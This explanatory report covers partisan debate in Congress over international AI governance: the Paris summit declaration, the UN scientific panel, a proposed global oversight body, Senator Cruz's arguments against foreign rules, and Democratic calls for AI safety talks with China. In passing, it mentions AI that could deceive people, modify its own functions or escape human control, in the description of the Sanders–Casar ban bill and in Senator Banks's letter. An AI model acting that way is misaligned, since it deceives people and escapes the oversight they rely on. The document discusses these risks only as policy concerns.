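# Republican and Democratic Views in Congress on International AI Governance

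## The international decisions at issue and the powers of Congress

International AI governance means the declarations, standards, bodies and agreements through which several countries try to guide or limit artificial intelligence. American companies build the most capable models, so US participation makes a considerable difference to any such effort. Since February 2025 the country has mostly stayed out. The Trump administration declined to sign a declaration at a summit in Paris, voted against appointing the members of a United Nations scientific panel, and did not join about twenty governments that called for a global oversight body.

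Members of Congress have argued about these decisions ever since. Republicans have mostly defended them and Democrats have mostly criticized them, though the parties divide less clearly on China and the testing of AI models. Congress made none of these decisions, and a president can make all of them alone, so much of the argument in Congress is an attempt to influence, endorse or work around the president's decisions.

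### The Paris declaration

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. It followed summits at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, both of which dealt mainly with safety. The Paris summit had a wider agenda and ended with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence" (the Paris declaration).

The full text, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, sets out six priorities. The signatories want to narrow digital divides by widening access to AI, and to keep the technology "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also want innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet", and closer international coordination. The text then lists some practical projects: a platform to support AI in the public interest,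 an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on work. Gender equality and linguistic diversity are among the matters listed for "global reflection".

The declaration is not legally binding. It contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and it uses courteous diplomatic verbs such as "recognize", "acknowledge", "commend" and "take note". It also sets no rules on dangerous AI systems. Safety, as the earlier summits understood it, gets one short paragraph, which praises the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there.

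In one passage that did have consequences, the signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start two new UN processes, a scientific panel on AI and a "Global Dialogue" on how to govern it. Governments had already agreed to both in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. The American refusal to sign in Paris and the later American vote in New York were therefore partly about the same processes.

The Canadian government lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Press counts differ, probably because the list was still growing when reporters filed their stories. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, writing for Reuters, reported the French presidency's remark that more countries might sign in the hours after the event. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia signed, but the United States and Britain did not. People from more than 100 countries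 attended, so other countries also did not sign, but the American and British absences from the list drew the most attention.

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation and addressed the summit on its second day. "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", he warned, as Hallam reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). He added that American AI "will not be co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship". His examples of bad regulation were two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, which governs privacy. He argued that both impose compliance costs that smaller companies cannot bear. He also warned about cheap technology from "authoritarian regimes" and, without naming China, said that partnership with such suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian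 master".

Very little of that is about the declaration. Vance attacked European laws that regulators can enforce with fines, whereas the Paris declaration regulated nobody. Pineau and colleagues noted that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing, so the speech has had to serve as the explanation. It works better as a statement of the administration's general outlook. The administration thought international AI meetings might help European-style rules spread, and it did not want to endorse them.

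Britain objected that the document had too little in it, whereas the United States objected to too much regulation. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" about national security. Britain's reasons therefore differ from those of American politicians who cite its refusal in support of their own position.

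### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created the two bodies that the Paris declaration had mentioned. The UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes them as a panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI, and the Global Dialogue, a forum where governments discuss policy and look for common ground.

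The AI resolution passed without a recorded vote, and Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the "consensus" on it. The United States could have forced a vote, as it did at the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text.

Six months later the United States changed course. On February 12, 2026, the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, normally a formality, and the American representative asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states took no recorded position.

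The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports the American objection. The US representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In this view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

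The panel that the Assembly created has the job of publishing an annual report that pulls together existing research. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and cannot regulate a company or instruct a government, so the charge that the UN is trying to regulate AI, read literally, does not describe the panel. The charge makes more sense as a worry about what such a body leads to, since a shared scientific assessment is often the first step toward shared rules, and the resolution itself gives the Global Dialogue the aim of strengthening global AI governance. Supporters would not dispute that connection. Spain's representative told the Assembly that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

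Almost no other country joined the United States in voting against the panel. Ukraine said that it supported the panel but abstained because of one Russian nominee, whom its representative accused of close ties to Russian state institutions. The EU's members welcomed the panel in a joint statement with Canada, Australia, Israel, South Korea and several others. Britain, which was also missing from the Paris list, did not vote against the panel. Its representative asked the new members to publish their working procedures so that people could trust their reports.

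In June 2026, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations chronology.

### The call for an oversight body

On September 21, 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate, a group of governments went well beyond both earlier texts. They urged "binding safety measures" for advanced AI, in the words of AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and warned that development could outpace the ability to control it. The statement, published by the Dutch government, asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. According to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), the body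 would set and enforce standards. The signatories proposed only "exploring" such a body and had not agreed to found one.

Reports put the number of signatory countries at 20 or 21, including Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, and some also count the European Union or its Commission. The United States did not sign, as Hallas (2026) pointed out in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, and neither did China. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) treated the absence of the two countries that lead in building AI as the main doubt about the proposal to oversee it.

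President Trump answered at the Assembly the next day. He said his country "totally rejects" efforts to build what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also quotes his promise to "encourage it, not rein it in" and his assurance that the country would watch the technology closely and keep its lead safely and responsibly. For members of Congress, this September 2026 speech fixed the administration's position more firmly than its refusal to sign one vague document in Paris in February 2025, because the speech rejected the whole idea of international control.

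### What Congress can and cannot do

Under the Constitution, the president negotiates with other countries. How much say Congress then gets depends on the kind of commitment they reach.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 take part. The House of Representatives has no vote. Presidents often avoid treaties because this threshold is so high. Some binding agreements instead go through both chambers as ordinary legislation, as trade deals usually do, and others rest on powers the president already has.

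The president can sign a non-binding declaration without a vote in Congress. Congress could not have made the administration sign in Paris, nor could it easily have stopped a different president from signing. The same is true of votes at the UN, where the American representative follows the president's instructions. Since 2023 a federal law has required the executive branch to send Congress the texts of important non-binding instruments that the country joins, but this requirement does not apply when the country refuses to join.

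The September proposal is different because a body that enforced standards on American companies would almost certainly need a treaty or a statute, which Congress could block. Congress has not had to do so, since the president rejected the proposal first.

Congress has other powers, the strongest of which is passing laws. A law can create an office, set its duties, require it to work with foreign counterparts, or restrict what companies may sell abroad. The executive branch can change or abolish an office that has no statute behind it without asking Congress, as the Commerce Department did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025. But passing a law is hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

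Congress can also influence international bodies directly through funding. Laws passed in 1990 and 1994 forbid American funding for any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organization, did so in 2011, the Obama administration had to stop paying, although it wanted to remain an active member. Congress could try a similar restriction if it opposed the AI panel, or set aside money for American participation if it supported the panel, though it could not force the president to participate enthusiastically.

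Congress's other tools work only by persuasion. Committees hold hearings, members write letters to officials, and either chamber can pass a resolution that states an opinion. These have no legal force, but they can matter a good deal when they show how a future vote would go. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. Congress has held no such vote on any of the three international decisions on AI, so lawmakers' views have to be inferred from weaker evidence, such as speeches, letters, questions to witnesses, and sponsored bills. Bills are usually better evidence than remarks at hearings because they commit their sponsors to a definite text.

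### Who controls Congress

As of December 5, 2026, Republicans hold both chambers of Congress, as they have since January 2025. Democrats won both in the November 3 midterms, which will give them full control for the first time since 2023 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027.

| Chamber | Going into the election | From January 3, 2027 |
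|---|---|---|
| Senate | 53 Republicans; 47 Democrats and allied independents | 56 Democrats and allied independents; 44 Republicans |
| House | 218 Republicans; 214 Democrats; 3 vacant seats | At least 260 Democrats; at least 173 Republicans; 2 Louisiana seats awaiting runoffs |

One Senate seat may change parties before the new Congress begins. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won the special election for the Ohio seat that Vance gave up to become vice president. The appointed Republican's term ends on December 15. Brown (2026) told supporters in *Answering your questions* that he could be sworn in then if the Senate is still in session, and otherwise on January 3. Republicans would keep their majority until the new year either way.

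The Democrats' new majorities are large, but not large enough for them to act alone on foreign policy. With 56 senators, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to approve a treaty. Overriding a veto also takes eleven Republican senators, plus 290 votes in the House, at least 28 more than Democrats will have after the runoffs. Trump can keep refusing declarations until his term ends in January 2029.

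Democrats will gain control of the agenda. The majority party chairs the committees, so it picks the subjects of hearings, calls most of the witnesses, can issue subpoenas, and decides which bills reach the floor. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse on January 3 and have to be reintroduced. Senate Democrats were already debating in November how to put guardrails on AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Until then Republicans chair the committees, and nearly everything Congress has said or done about the Paris declaration and its successors dates from their two years in charge.

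## The Republican case against international AI rules

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, until the new Congress begins. He was arguing against foreign influence on American AI policy before the Paris summit, and he has made all three of the main Republican arguments: that foreign rules would slow American companies, that they would give unelected officials power over what Americans may build and say, and that a country that holds itself back will lose the lead to China. Politicians tend to treat these arguments as one, but they rest on different evidence and are not equally strong.

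### Cruz's 2024 letter

All three arguments appear in a letter that Cruz sent to Attorney General Merrick Garland on November 21, 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Cruz was then the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the Senate Commerce Committee, which published the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He complained that European governments were no longer content to regulate American internet companies in Europe and "have now moved to regulate within the United States, too". His example was a conference that week in San Francisco, hosted by Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government office that studies and tests advanced models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit.

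Cruz called the European Union's AI Act "onerous". He wrote that some technocrats and academics believe AI poses severe risks and want binding global standards. He argued that these standards would let "unelected bureaucrats" supervise AI companies and their products, and that following Europe would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation".

Cruz also had a constitutional complaint. In April 2024 the Biden administration signed a memorandum with Britain on how to evaluate AI models, and in September it signed the first international treaty on AI, drawn up by the Council of Europe. Cruz said that the administration had not given Congress the memorandum or sent the treaty to the Senate, and that Congress had never told it to coordinate AI policy with Europe. A senator of either party could make this complaint about any president, whatever the agreements contained. But neither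 document could compel an American company to do anything, since the memorandum dealt with testing methods and a treaty does not bind the United States until the country ratifies it.

Cruz also overstated the British institute's power when he called it the country's "AI regulator", since it cannot license, ban or fine anyone.

Cruz's charge of censorship depends on what "safety" means. He says the technocrats and academics who worry about AI define its risks as disinformation, bias and environmental harm. If that were all they meant, safety rules would largely be rules about speech. He had some evidence for this, since federal guidance for developers of generative AI did list misinformation and hate speech among the harms to reduce. But the San Francisco conference was about testing models and deciding what level of risk is too high, and another federal draft that Cruz criticized was about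 the misuse of powerful models, for instance to develop weapons or attack computer networks. A government can test for those dangers without deciding what people may say.

### The allegation against GovAI

The letter's legal argument rested on the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law. FARA does not forbid political work in the United States on behalf of a "foreign principal", but it requires the people who do it to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities and payments. A foreign principal can be a private organization as well as a government, so Cruz did not need to show that British officials controlled GovAI. He argued that its American branch was "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, run by leaders in Britain, and that most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens.

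Cruz's examples of political work were GovAI's comments on federal AI policy, its staff's lobbying in Washington, the conference, and its appearance at the Senate's AI Insight Forum. He also suspected that GovAI had helped shape the federal draft on misuse, which cites the organization several times. FARA exempts purely academic work, but Cruz argued that an organization that advocates policies cannot use the exemption.

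Much of this activity was public, and Cruz took several of the details from GovAI's own annual report. The AI Insight Forum was an awkward example for his case because two Republican senators, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, had helped organize it. Whether GovAI had to register is a narrower legal question. It depends on who directed the work and for whom, and Cruz's letter contains more evidence about where GovAI's leaders lived than about any instructions they gave.

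Cruz's press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, describes a request that the Justice Department investigate, but his letter asked for documents by December 12 to help with his own investigation. He requested any record of GovAI's registration, the department's correspondence with GovAI about FARA, and communications with GovAI or other foreign counterparts under a departmental AI initiative.

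A GovAI spokesperson said it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). The Justice Department did not immediately answer a reporter's question about whether it would respond to Cruz, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

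The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), thought the letter could lead the Justice Department to look harder at foreign-controlled groups working on AI. But in February 2025 Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments, a standard that a think tank filing public comments would probably not meet.

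### Europe as a warning

On May 8, 2025, Cruz, by then chairman, held a hearing on competition with China. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four urged Congress to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. They knew the industry well and ran companies that would have to bear the cost of new rules.

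Cruz said the United States faced a choice between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe", according to the transcript of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He argued that investment and productivity boomed after Congress deregulated telecommunications and suspended new internet taxes in the 1990s, while Europe chose heavy regulation and fell behind. He also credited President Clinton with treaties that protected American intellectual property and technology exports, so he evidently does not object to international agreements that help American companies.

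Other Republicans also drew comparisons with Europe. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said that the EU had chosen to "regulate first and ask questions later". Eric Schmitt of Missouri was more worried about speech. He described a European "censorship regime" and feared that AI systems would police misinformation.

When Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe, Altman said that OpenAI often launches a product everywhere except the EU and a few other places, because a model must go through a long process there first. This is better evidence for the Republican case than most of what Cruz offered, because it connects a particular kind of rule to longer waits for some products in Europe. It does not show that regulation is why Europe has so few large AI companies of its own.

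Earlier in the hearing, Cruz had asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the EU's. Altman said it would be "disastrous", and the others broadly agreed. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that he did not think anybody on his side was proposing "European style preapproval". He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, and that some policy was good but could easily go too far.

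Much of the disagreement was about milder measures. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards. Three witnesses said yes, and Altman said it could be helpful but was not needed. Cruz answered that "standards is often code word for regulations" and that stifling internet standards had killed technology in Europe. He cited California's S.B. 1047 as an example of states copying the EU and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it.

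The California example also shows that Cruz mostly uses Europe to argue against domestic rules. His targets that day were President Biden's executive order and state legislation, and his opening statement did not mention the Paris declaration. His argument against copying European law applies to joining other countries in a statement or a scientific panel only if such cooperation leads the United States to copy that law.

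Smith thought staying out could have the same result. He told Young that the United States never passed a national privacy law while Europe passed two, and that most American companies of any size now follow European privacy law at home because a single system is more efficient. He wanted the country to adopt a light set of rules and win support for it abroad, saying "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing". Young called this position "eminently reasonable". Both senators want light regulation, but Young concludes that the United States should help write international standards before others do.

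### What the growth figures show

Cruz's main evidence about Europe is a comparison of its economic growth with America's. He said the two economies were virtually identical in size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed virtually all of the difference to "tech and the shale revolution". He added that EU firms receive 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of what American companies get. He later repeated the growth comparison at two media summits, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.

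The totals are about right at market exchange rates, but much of the gap has nothing to do with technology. Part of it comes from population growth, which raises total output even if productivity stays the same. The US population has grown by roughly 30 percent since 1993, while that of the EU's current members has grown by well under 10 percent. Adjusting for Europe's lower prices also shrinks the difference between the two economies to less than 10 percent. Cruz did not say which countries he was counting, and the EU had 12 members in 1993, including Britain, but now has 27 without it.

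Shale is also a problem for the argument, because Cruz names it as one of only two causes of the gap. Even by his own account, internet regulation cannot explain all of it. American companies learned to extract oil and gas from rock that had been too costly to drill, and their success owed a lot to geology and to landowners' rights over minerals.

Europe does lag far behind in technology. Cruz said that an EU Commission report "directly blames" regulation for the funding gap. He did not name the report, but he probably meant the one on competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote for the Commission in 2024. Draghi criticized European technology rules, but he also blamed divided national markets, a shortage of venture capital and high energy prices. Intrator made a similar point about divided markets at the hearing when he complained that each EU country has its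 own rules. Companies facing 27 different sets of rules might prefer one common set, which is also what Cruz wants for the 50 American states.

The dates of EU laws also fit poorly with Cruz's claim to the summits that Europe took a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach" at the dawn of the internet. The EU did adopt strict data protection rules in 1995, but its main law on online commerce, passed in 2000, barred member states from requiring prior authorization for internet services and shielded companies from liability for much of what their users posted. The laws that American politicians complain about most came later, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024.

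Regulation may well have held European technology back, and Altman's delays are a plausible example of how. Cruz's figures cannot measure how much it did so, because they compare two economies that differed in many other ways over three decades.

### The September hearing and foreign censorship

On September 10, 2025, a Commerce subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the administration's AI Action Plan. Cruz's opening statement was mainly about the race with China and his SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal rules. Most of his questions were about such waivers and about overriding state AI laws. He spent less time on foreign censorship, and he did not mention Europe or repeat the growth figures. In his prepared remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz*, he promised to counter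 attempts by "foreign governments to censor Americans". He dropped the word "foreign" when he delivered the speech, but in his last question he asked how to push back on other countries' censorship rules when they affect public debate in America.

Kratsios replied that bodies that set technical standards could play "a very critical role", according to the Senate Commerce Committee transcript *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). This was an odd answer because Cruz distrusts unelected international bodies, and nobody elects the members of standards organizations. It makes sense if the real concern is who writes the standards. Cruz noted, without objecting, that the Action Plan directs the government to advocate international AI governance that reflects American values.

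Ted Budd of North Carolina, the Republican chairing the hearing, said many had feared that Biden's executive order was an "over-regulatory, European styled approach". John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about a national law with risk assessments, disclosure requirements and privacy protections. Kratsios answered that a single AI regulation would follow the EU's path, which he said had ended in "a pretty sad situation" for innovators there. He preferred to let each agency regulate AI in its own field, so that the rules for medical diagnosis would differ from those for self-driving cars. Hickenlooper said he understood, but that some needs, such as letting people know what is AI-generated, are common to every field. Kratsios agreed only that research on detecting such content deserved funding.

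Cantwell asked whether the United States could form a "technology NATO" with like-minded countries on AI standards or innovation. Kratsios saw a big opportunity to work with allies, but he described it as a program to export American technology that would include allied companies' products. He did not mention giving allies a say in the rules.

### The race with China

In September, Cruz said that the country that leads in AI will shape how the world governs it, and that a Chinese victory would risk "an order built on surveillance and coercion". In May, Schmitt and Lummis had estimated the American lead in AI models at about six months or less, which is short enough that even a modest delay looks dangerous.

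The argument that international rules would help China is strongest against rules that only Americans would obey. China would also gain if several countries restrained their companies and it did not. A rule that China followed too would not give it that advantage, but Republicans who reject such agreements generally doubt that China would comply. Some Republicans still favor talks with Beijing.

Cruz also assumes that China leaves its AI companies alone. His 2024 letter contrasted "onerous, unnecessary regulations" with China's effort to build its own AI ecosystems. But since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. These rules mostly concern political content, and the state supports the same companies in other ways, so the rules are not a good model. Still, China came within months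 of the United States in AI while requiring a form of the prior approval that Cruz says killed technology in Europe.

Smith defined the race differently, saying in May that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts. He told the committee that America had to win the trust of the 78 percent of people who live in neither China nor the United States. If he is right, some shared standards might help American companies sell abroad. Kratsios came close to this view when he told Young that China had proposed a global AI organization in Shanghai to issue rules for the world. He took the proposal as a reason for the United States to lead on standards, though it could equally be a reason to worry about leaving international bodies to China.

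### America First and the United Nations

Some Republican opposition to the UN has little to do with AI. Supporters of America First, the outlook associated with President Trump, distrust international bodies in general and judge commitments by their direct benefit to the United States. The strongest example in Congress is the DEFUND Act ("Disengaging Entirely from the United Nations Debacle"), which Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Chip Roy of Texas introduced in February 2025. The bill would withdraw the United States from the UN, repeal the 1945 law that governs American participation, end American funding, and require the Senate's consent to rejoin.

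The bill does not mention AI. Lee and Roy introduced an earlier version in 2023, before the UN created its AI panel in August 2025. The sponsors complained about older issues, such as the cost of membership, the UN's treatment of Israel and the influence of hostile governments. The bill would take the United States out of all the UN's work, including its work on AI, but supporting it is not evidence of a lawmaker's views on AI governance in particular.

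Cruz's objections are specifically about AI, and he directs them at Europe and the Biden administration. His 2024 letter does not mention the UN, and no senator brought up the new UN panel or the Paris declaration at the September hearing.

Cruz's arguments fit some of the administration's later decisions better than others. Neither the Paris declaration nor the UN panel can slow a company down, but the September 2026 proposal for an oversight body is much closer to what he warned about in 2024, when no government had yet agreed to anything like it.

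## The Democratic case for shared rules, and both parties' doubts about China

Some Democrats in Congress want the kind of binding international rules that Cruz warned about. In September 2026, 17 senators and 29 House members signed letters asking the Trump administration to negotiate with China on AI safety. They wanted testing standards, red lines and ways to check compliance, whereas the Paris declaration, issued 19 months earlier, had almost nothing on dangerous AI systems. A lawmaker could support all of these measures and still think, as the British government did, that the Paris text was too vague to sign. The letters are therefore weak evidence of what these Democrats thought about the US refusal to sign it.

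### The September 2026 appeals

Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on September 23 for a three-day state visit, and Democrats wanted Trump to raise AI with him. By September 14, House Democrats were circulating a broader request, a letter from Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona that urged Trump to lead "a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" for AI, according to *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026). A week later, about twenty governments called for a global oversight body, but without the American leadership Ansari wanted.

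The House letter of September 18 concentrated on China. Gregory Meeks of New York led it with two Californians, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, and 26 other Democrats signed, including Ansari. Meeks is the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so he would normally become its chairman in January. The letter went to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists its four aims:

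- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a permanent channel for handling AI emergencies and reporting anomalous events
- action on the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI risks

The signers argued that AI could help someone create a deadly pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and that people in one country can misuse a model trained in another. American law alone cannot address that danger because Congress has no power over how a Chinese company trains its models. Yet the signers wrote that the two leading AI powers have "no reliable means to inform one another" of risks.

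An emergency channel would be much easier to agree on than red lines. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, even though they agreed on little else. To set red lines, the United States and China would have to decide which AI capabilities are too dangerous to build, and each would want to know whether the other was building them anyway.

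Two other Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu of California and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, asked Trump to get Xi's commitment that humans will control any decision to launch nuclear weapons. They said this was already American policy, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Xi had already affirmed the same principle in general terms with President Biden in November 2024.

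### The Van Hollen letter

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland sent a more ambitious letter on September 23, the day Xi arrived. Sixteen colleagues signed it, including Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. They made up a little over a third of the Senate's Democrats and allied independents.

The senators wanted a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their list of subjects for the talks: standards for developing and testing models, oversight and monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agree on. The senators were particularly worried about human control because both countries are putting AI into their armed forces, including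 unmanned systems.

They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Because both countries would pause, the usual Republican objection that the US would lose the race applies only if China cheats.

The senators considered existing safeguards inadequate in both the United States and China. In the United States, companies submit models for testing before release under a voluntary scheme. The senators were unsure how consistently China applies its own testing and registration rules. They did not want stronger American safeguards to wait for an agreement with Beijing.

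They wrote that whatever the two countries agree on "will serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide". This helps explain why lawmakers who want global rules put so much effort into talks between two governments. Unlike the Paris declaration, Van Hollen's approach would start with obligations for the two countries that matter most and involve others later.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

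On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent allied with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban AI with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

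The bill would pause development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. In May 2025, Schatz had doubted that anybody on his side wanted European-style preapproval, and this bill goes further than the European approach.

The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. But the American ban and pause would not depend on those agreements, so the Republican argument about the race with China applies fully to this bill. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

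Sanders answered that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. If he is right about the danger, reaching superintelligence first would not protect the United States, because a system nobody can control also threatens the country that builds it. But the bill would give up part of the country's lead for nothing if he is wrong, so its supporters need to be much surer about the risk than someone who only wants the two governments to talk.

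Sanders also wants a treaty. Earlier in the month, he had urged Trump to negotiate one with Xi, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

### Whether China would keep an agreement

The main objection to all of these proposals is that China would cheat. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, carefully made this objection in a letter to Bessent, Rubio and three other officials dated May 14, 2026, when Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing. His office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026) includes the full text.

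Banks thought it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with China but naive to seek a "grand bargain" or something like nuclear arms control. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party has a long history of deception and broken international commitments, that compliance would be harder to monitor for AI than for nuclear weapons, and that America's adversaries have often violated nuclear agreements anyway.

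On the dangers of AI, Banks is closer to Van Hollen than to Cruz. He wrote that there are "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control, and he criticized a laissez-faire approach for neglecting serious threats. He was writing shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed major weaknesses in widely used software.

Van Hollen and his colleagues used the Cold War to argue the opposite. They wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still reached nuclear agreements that included ways to verify compliance.

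History gives some support to both arguments. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. It also broke a 1972 treaty on missile defenses by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 let inspectors visit missile sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Verification did not stop all Soviet cheating, but it made cheating easier to catch than it was under the biological weapons treaty.

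Banks is probably right that AI would be harder to monitor than missiles, which inspectors can count, because a model is a file that people can copy. The biggest training runs need data centers large enough for satellites to see, so a country would struggle to hide all of its capacity. But satellite pictures can't show what the chips are computing. To find out, each side would probably need inspectors or monitoring equipment in the other's most sensitive facilities, which the American government and AI companies might dislike as much as the Chinese would.

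Representative Ro Khanna of California called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". He is the ranking member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee is critical of Beijing, and before the visit it released a video calling Xi "the biggest opponent of freedom and liberty in the world", according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026).

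The Van Hollen letter asked the two governments to discuss technical ways of checking compliance and to commit to detailed work on them. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an AI agreement can be verified, though the proposal is not itself evidence that verification is possible.

Banks suggested a way to negotiate without relying on trust. He wrote that it is worth asking China to adopt any AI policy the United States would want for its own security, even knowing that China might cheat. Several Democratic requests seem to pass this test. The United States already wants humans to control its nuclear weapons, and it has its own reasons to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It would also lose little by setting up an emergency channel, even if China never used it honestly.

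A mutual pause would not meet Banks's standard for talks. He believes America must be the first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, because such systems might improve themselves rapidly. It is less clear whether mandatory testing would meet it. Banks asked the officials when the government should require companies to provide their models, test results or reports of incidents. If Congress decided that the country needed those rules whatever China did, testing would meet his standard.

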